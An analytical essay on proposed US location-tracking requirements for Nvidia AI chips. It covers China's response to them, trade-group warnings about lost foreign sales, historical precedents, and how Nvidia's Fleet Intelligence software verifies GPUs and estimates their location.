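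Beijing's limits may not be the only reason for the halt. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia ‘no longer’ shipping Hopper data centre AI chips to China* (2026) linked it to tighter US export curbs, and CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026) reported that Nvidia's China business was also under heightened scrutiny in the US. It would be a mistake to attribute the whole loss to Chinese distrust.

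### What was Beijing trying to do?

If officials really feared a remote shutdown, they should have been strictest where a shutdown would hurt the state most, and at least as worried about the H200 as about the H20. The August 2025 notices fit the first prediction well, as does the Ministry of State Security's warning, which came before the summons. The evidence fits the second prediction less well. By the summer of 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, which increased the supposed danger, yet Beijing was letting ByteDance and Tencent install thousands of the more powerful H200s. A security official might answer that the risk is acceptable for a private company's AI training but not for a ministry. That is possible, but it suggests that Beijing was willing to accept some risk of a shutdown to pursue other goals.

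Chen put more weight on politics. In Chen's view, Beijing used the summons to show a domestic audience that it could stand up to Washington, and to show American negotiators that China might stop buying. This would explain the timing, just after the Stockholm talks, and why the CAC questioned Nvidia without stopping its sales. Chen pointed out that such summonses often end quietly. But if Beijing was bargaining, it should have eased its pressure when it got a better offer. The H200 was a much better offer, and Beijing still restricted it for months. China's Ministry of Commerce had also denied that the United States unblocked the H20 at China's request, though it might well have denied this even if China was bargaining.

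Beijing's aim of supporting domestic chipmakers explains most of what happened after the summer of 2025. Consistent with that aim, it admitted foreign chips only where Chinese ones fell short and asked buyers to justify each exception. Analysts told Feng that the limited approvals were meant to ease a temporary bottleneck in training while Chinese manufacturers caught up. The research firm Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* also argued that Washington's hope of keeping China dependent on American AI technology did not fit Beijing's push for self-reliance. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had made that hope public in July 2025, when they described the H20 as not advanced and said that selling it could curb Huawei's growth in China. Geopolitechs reports that Chinese scepticism about the H20 rose sharply afterwards.

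These explanations could all be true, and different agencies may have had different motives. The CAC and the Ministry of State Security are responsible for guarding against foreign control, while other officials wanted customers for Huawei. In my reading of the record, industrial policy explains the lasting limits on purchases, while security and bargaining better explain the form and date of the summons.

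### Lost trust or a pretext?

Opponents of the Chip Security Act can cite the summons as proof that even a proposal damages trust. The CAC named the proposal as a ground for the summons before any law required tracking, and it did not show that the H20 contained tracking technology. Nvidia had to defend itself, and said that its chips had no such feature.

However, the damage came through the government, which kept Chinese companies' purchases small. These companies faced growing demand for computing power, and several of the largest bought about 10,000 H200s each when officials allowed it. If talk of tracking had put them off, Beijing would hardly have needed to send notices against the H20 or ration the H200.

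Beijing would probably have found other grounds anyway. It shut Micron out of critical infrastructure two years before the Chip Security Act existed. In August 2025, Nvidia's agreement to pay the US government 15% of its H20 revenue in return for export licences added to Chinese mistrust of the chip (The Star's *Voice of doubt in Nvidia’s H20 chips grows louder in China* (2025)). With so many grievances in the same few weeks, nobody can say how many sales Nvidia lost because of the tracking proposal.

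The sales record therefore better supports the view that the accusation was a pretext, though a pretext can still matter. American lawmakers and researchers had publicly described how chips might be tracked or disabled, which let the CAC present its suspicion as something Americans had admitted. Unlike most other buyers, China also had reason to oppose location checks because they could lead to investigations of chips smuggled into the country. For H20s sold there lawfully, the checks would give Washington little information it didn't already have from the export licence.

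## Would required tracking drive foreign customers away?

Few governments other than China's discourage companies from buying Nvidia's chips, so elsewhere the effect of tracking on sales depends on what buyers think. A cloud company in Malaysia, for example, may expect to run its chips for several years. If US law made those chips report their location, the company could read the law and watch the outgoing messages, but it could not examine every layer of the firmware, which Nvidia can later replace. It would also have to guess what Congress might require next. Foster said in November 2026 that he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year, requiring licences to operate advanced GPUs, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). A competitor could appeal to such buyers by offering a chip without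 tracking, even if it could find nothing wrong with the American one.

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade group, warned in a September 2025 letter that Chinese chipmakers would market their products as "tracking-free". Mike Flynn of ITI repeated the warning in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, written the week before the House Foreign Affairs Committee took up the bill in March 2026.

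Flynn argues that a government mandate for location checks would feed allies' worries about American technology at a bad time, when some countries are looking to replace American software with open-source alternatives and others have banned government use of certain US software. He calls those worries "unfounded". He does not argue that the checks themselves are dangerous, and he accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons for them. He also objected that the version then before the committee mentioned "workload verification methods", which could make buyers fear that Washington wanted to know what they were computing. This objection seems stronger than the one about location, since most companies care more about keeping their work secret than about hiding where their data centre is. The June 2026 amendment no longer names workload verification.

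The Semiconductor Industry Association said in March 2026 that rushing to require "complex, costly, and unproven security features" could undermine global trust in American chips. Its president, John Neuffer, objected specifically to "on-chip mechanisms". Versions of the bill since July 2025 also allow audits and owners' certificates, which need no mechanism on the chip, although the Commerce Department could still require one.

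The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives some reason to doubt that location verification would be "costly". *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, its paper, estimates that the firmware update would cost under $1 million and that a worldwide network of 100 to 500 landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The $12.5 million is about 0.01% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter that ended in October 2026. Companies would also have to pay for audits, legal work and responses to failed checks, and CSIS does not estimate those costs.

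### Looking for a precedent

CSIS nevertheless worries about trust and cites two precedents. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered or backed away from buying the American F-35 fighter jet, partly because they feared US control through its software. According to CSIS, European and Asian companies also sold alternatives to the Clipper Chip by appealing to privacy and sovereignty, and American companies lost business.

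The F-35 example fits kill switches better than location checks, because a government that buys the fighter worries that the US government could stop it from flying. CSIS says rising costs and a wish for autonomy also influenced the three countries. Clipper was a closer match in that buyers distrusted a feature the US government wanted, but that feature was for reading private messages. CSIS does not say how much business American companies lost in either case.

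Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013 allow a rougher but more useful comparison, because analysts forecast the damage at the time. That June, newspapers began publishing documents from Snowden, a former NSA contractor, which showed that the agency obtained foreigners' data from American internet companies. In August, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, estimated that US cloud providers would lose $22 billion to $35 billion over three years. He assumed they would eventually lose 10% to 20% of the foreign market to European and Asian rivals. James Staten of the research firm Forrester thought the damage to the wider industry could reach $180 billion.

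Some customers did leave. The German government announced in 2014 that it would end a contract with the telecoms company Verizon, and executives at the network equipment maker Cisco said the disclosures had made some buyers hesitate. But revenue at Amazon's cloud business, the largest in the world, grew from about $3.1 billion in 2013 to $12.2 billion in 2016. This shows that a serious loss of trust can coexist with rapid growth when the product is good and the alternatives are weak. The forecasts may still have been right, since Amazon might have grown even faster without the disclosures, and its total includes American customers.

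Location checks should frighten buyers less than the 2013 disclosures did. The surveillance revealed then was secret and reached the contents of people's messages, whereas the Chip Security Act is public and a ping reveals only a rough location. But the Act would legally require location checks in the product, so a customer could not hope that its supplier would resist.

Buyers of AI chips also have few other suppliers to choose from. CSIS expects France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel to benefit because buyers may see their companies as politically neutral, but none of these countries has a company that sells AI chips on anything like Nvidia's scale. Chinese chipmakers are a more realistic threat, but in 2026 they could not meet all the demand at home, which is why Beijing let some companies buy Nvidia's H200. A buyer who distrusted Washington would also have to decide whether a Huawei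 chip would leave it less exposed to a foreign government. These limits may not last, and the trade argument will become stronger as Chinese chips improve.

### Could tracking increase sales?

Supporters of the Act reply that sellers could export more if they could show where their chips were. The August 2025 amendment, posted by the House Rules Committee (2025), predicts better detection of smuggling will allow more flexible export controls and "streamlined and larger shipments" to international partners. The CAIS Action Fund adds that companies, not the government, would prove the chips were in authorised places, and that on-site audits would suit data centres with no internet connection.

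The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule requiring licences for AI chip exports to Malaysia and four other countries gave the argument more practical importance. For a buyer in Malaysia, the alternative to a tracked Nvidia chip may now be a long wait for a licence, or no chip at all. The trade groups mostly compare a tracked American chip with an untracked one, which these buyers may not be able to get.

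International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that sells Nvidia systems and has its Asia-Pacific hub in Malaysia, would adopt Nvidia's tracking tool if this helped its customers get approval. "By all means, we're going to do it," its head of global sales, Richard Rudometkin, told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. He was less happy about the licence rule, which he said added another layer of compliance for honest customers who had already passed background checks, and he worried about "vilifying an entire region".

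This is one American reseller, and its offer depends on getting something in return. According to Martin's account, the November rule doesn't guarantee faster approval to buyers who accept tracking. CSIS recommends offering American technology on easier terms to companies that volunteer for verification. The Chip Security Act would require the checks without guaranteeing easier terms, so foreign buyers could have to accept tracking and still wait for approval.

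Six companies also made a commercial case for location verification in a June 2026 letter to congressional leaders. OECD's *US Industry Backs AI Chip Security Bill to Prevent Diversion to China* (2026) describes them as technology-tracking firms. According to ProPakistani's *US to Location Track AI Chips to Prevent China Exports*, which cites NBC News, the companies argued that better verification would make chipmakers and their customers more confident of complying with the law. They said this could bring more sales, bigger deals, faster approvals and access to more markets.

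Companies that sell tracking would gain from a law that requires it. GeoComply, whose main business is checking that online gamblers are in places where they may bet, has posted a February 2026 paper on its website that urges Congress to pass the Act and make location verification a core part of export controls. Such companies know whether location checks can work, so their technical opinion has some value, but they have no special knowledge of whether a foreign customer, such as a ministry in Jakarta, would still buy the chips. The amount they could earn from the law may also have shrunk since June, because Nvidia gives its own tool away.

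### What Fleet Intelligence collects

Nvidia's tool, Fleet Intelligence, is software for operators of large data centres. The operator installs a small program on each machine that contains GPUs. The program collects data on power use, temperature, memory errors, network connections and how hard each chip is working. It sends this data to a cloud service run by Nvidia, where the operator can see it on a dashboard. Nvidia made the tool generally available in May 2026 after trials with customers including the cloud companies Lambda and IREN.

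The agent also checks whether a GPU is genuine and unaltered:

1. It asks the GPU for measurements of its firmware and configuration.
2. The GPU signs them with a certificate stored on the device.
3. The agent sends the signed measurements to Nvidia's attestation service.
4. The service compares them with the values that Nvidia expects and reports a pass or a fail.

These checks run daily or on demand, but only on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation. Fleet Intelligence can monitor older Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, but cannot verify them this way.

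A pass shows which chip is responding but not where it is. An Nvidia official told Reuters in December 2025 that the software would estimate location from the time delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers (The Standard, *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*). This is the same principle as a ping check. The official expected the estimate to be about as precise as those of other internet services that guess a user's location, and Reuters' sources said it could indicate the country.

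Neither Nvidia's May 2026 post nor its *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* explains the timing method. In the guide, a new machine first appears as "Unassigned", and the customer then puts it into a "compute zone", such as a data centre, state or country. This label is useful to an honest operator, but a smuggler could enter a false location, so an auditor would also need the timing evidence. Nvidia also runs the servers, which creates the conflict of interest that CSET wanted to remove by involving a third party.

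The agent cannot turn a chip off. Nvidia said in December 2025 that the software only reads data and cannot change a GPU's configuration or operation. It added that its GPUs had no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors", which does not rule out tracking by software. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*, even if Nvidia learned through the software that some GPUs had reached China, it could not disable them, though it might work out how they got there.

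Nvidia has published the agent's source code, and customers can save a sample of its output to see what it would send. This partly addresses the worry that buyers cannot tell what a tracking feature does, but they still cannot inspect the firmware beneath the agent or see what Nvidia does with the data.

Foreign customers might object to the data collected. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service gives an American company a detailed record of how busy a foreign operator's machines are, and keeps it for 365 days unless the customer changes the setting. The location check that Nvidia's trade association opposes would be less intrusive in this respect, since a simple ping would send only a signed number.

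### From optional to required

Nvidia announced the software in December 2025, calling it "opt-in" and describing it as a way to save energy, prevent overheating and find failing parts. Nvidia did not mention smuggling in the announcement. Lambda's chief scientist later praised the tool for its alerts and reports on faults. Flynn was therefore right that some companies want such software for their own reasons.

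In the autumn of 2026, Nvidia began to make Fleet Intelligence a condition of partner status for some customers. On 6 November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that computing providers in the region had to register with the tool to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. A provider could still decline and go without the status.

Six days later, MIT Technology Review published Foster's account of his private talks with Nvidia. He said that in technical discussions of the bill's measures, the company's representatives had told him, "yeah, of course we can do this". He had not asked them why Nvidia did not adopt such tools voluntarily. Nvidia did not confirm the conversation, and Foster has an interest in the bill as a cosponsor. Nvidia's next actions make his account easier to believe.

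On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs for AI) outside the United States. Nvidia described the tool as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits, and said it already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is about a third of the number of H20s that Nvidia had reportedly ordered from TSMC by August 2025, so most of its chips are probably still outside the system. Nvidia also said it would keep inspecting chips at customers' sites.

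The release leaves out much of what a customer would want to know. It gives no start date, no list of the chips covered and no explanation of what happens to a company that refuses, as Voltgrid News points out. The release also does not specify whether BIS will receive data outside audits.

Three days later, in written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026) described Fleet Intelligence as technology "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling". Huang added that no company could stop smuggling alone. Nvidia was under heavy political pressure by then, so the change does not show that it had stopped worrying about customers. It may have judged that losing the confidence of Congress would do it more harm than losing the confidence of customers.

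### How customers might respond

Nvidia's decision makes it hard to argue that location checks are unworkable, at least for its newer chips. It also weakens the claim that such checks are inherently backdoors, since Nvidia calls its tool secure. A year earlier, software experts had told Reuters that Nvidia could build location checks without compromising security. Reber's defence of "optional software features" no longer applies to the tool, because neoclouds outside the United States cannot refuse it without breaking Nvidia's terms.

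Buyers might react differently to a law than to Nvidia's own requirement. Nvidia can drop or soften its requirement if customers complain, but it could not change a law. A law would also cover chips from Nvidia's American competitors, such as AMD. Under Nvidia's rule, a neocloud that dislikes tracking can buy from AMD instead, so Nvidia might lose more customers than it would under a law, but the United States might lose fewer. Still, Nvidia says the tool is for government audits, so a foreign customer may see little difference between its rule and a US law with the same purpose.

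Sales figures cannot yet show whether required tracking would drive foreign customers away. Nvidia announced the requirement, without a start date, five weeks after its last reported quarter ended, so even the quarter ending in January 2027 may reveal little. Sales in China cannot provide a test either, because Nvidia had stopped shipping its licensed Hopper products there two weeks before the announcement. Once the rule takes effect, the strongest evidence would be neoclouds in countries such as Malaysia switching to AMD or Huawei when they could have had Nvidia chips with the tool installed. Neoclouds that switch because they cannot get a US licence would not be evidence that tracking drives customers away.
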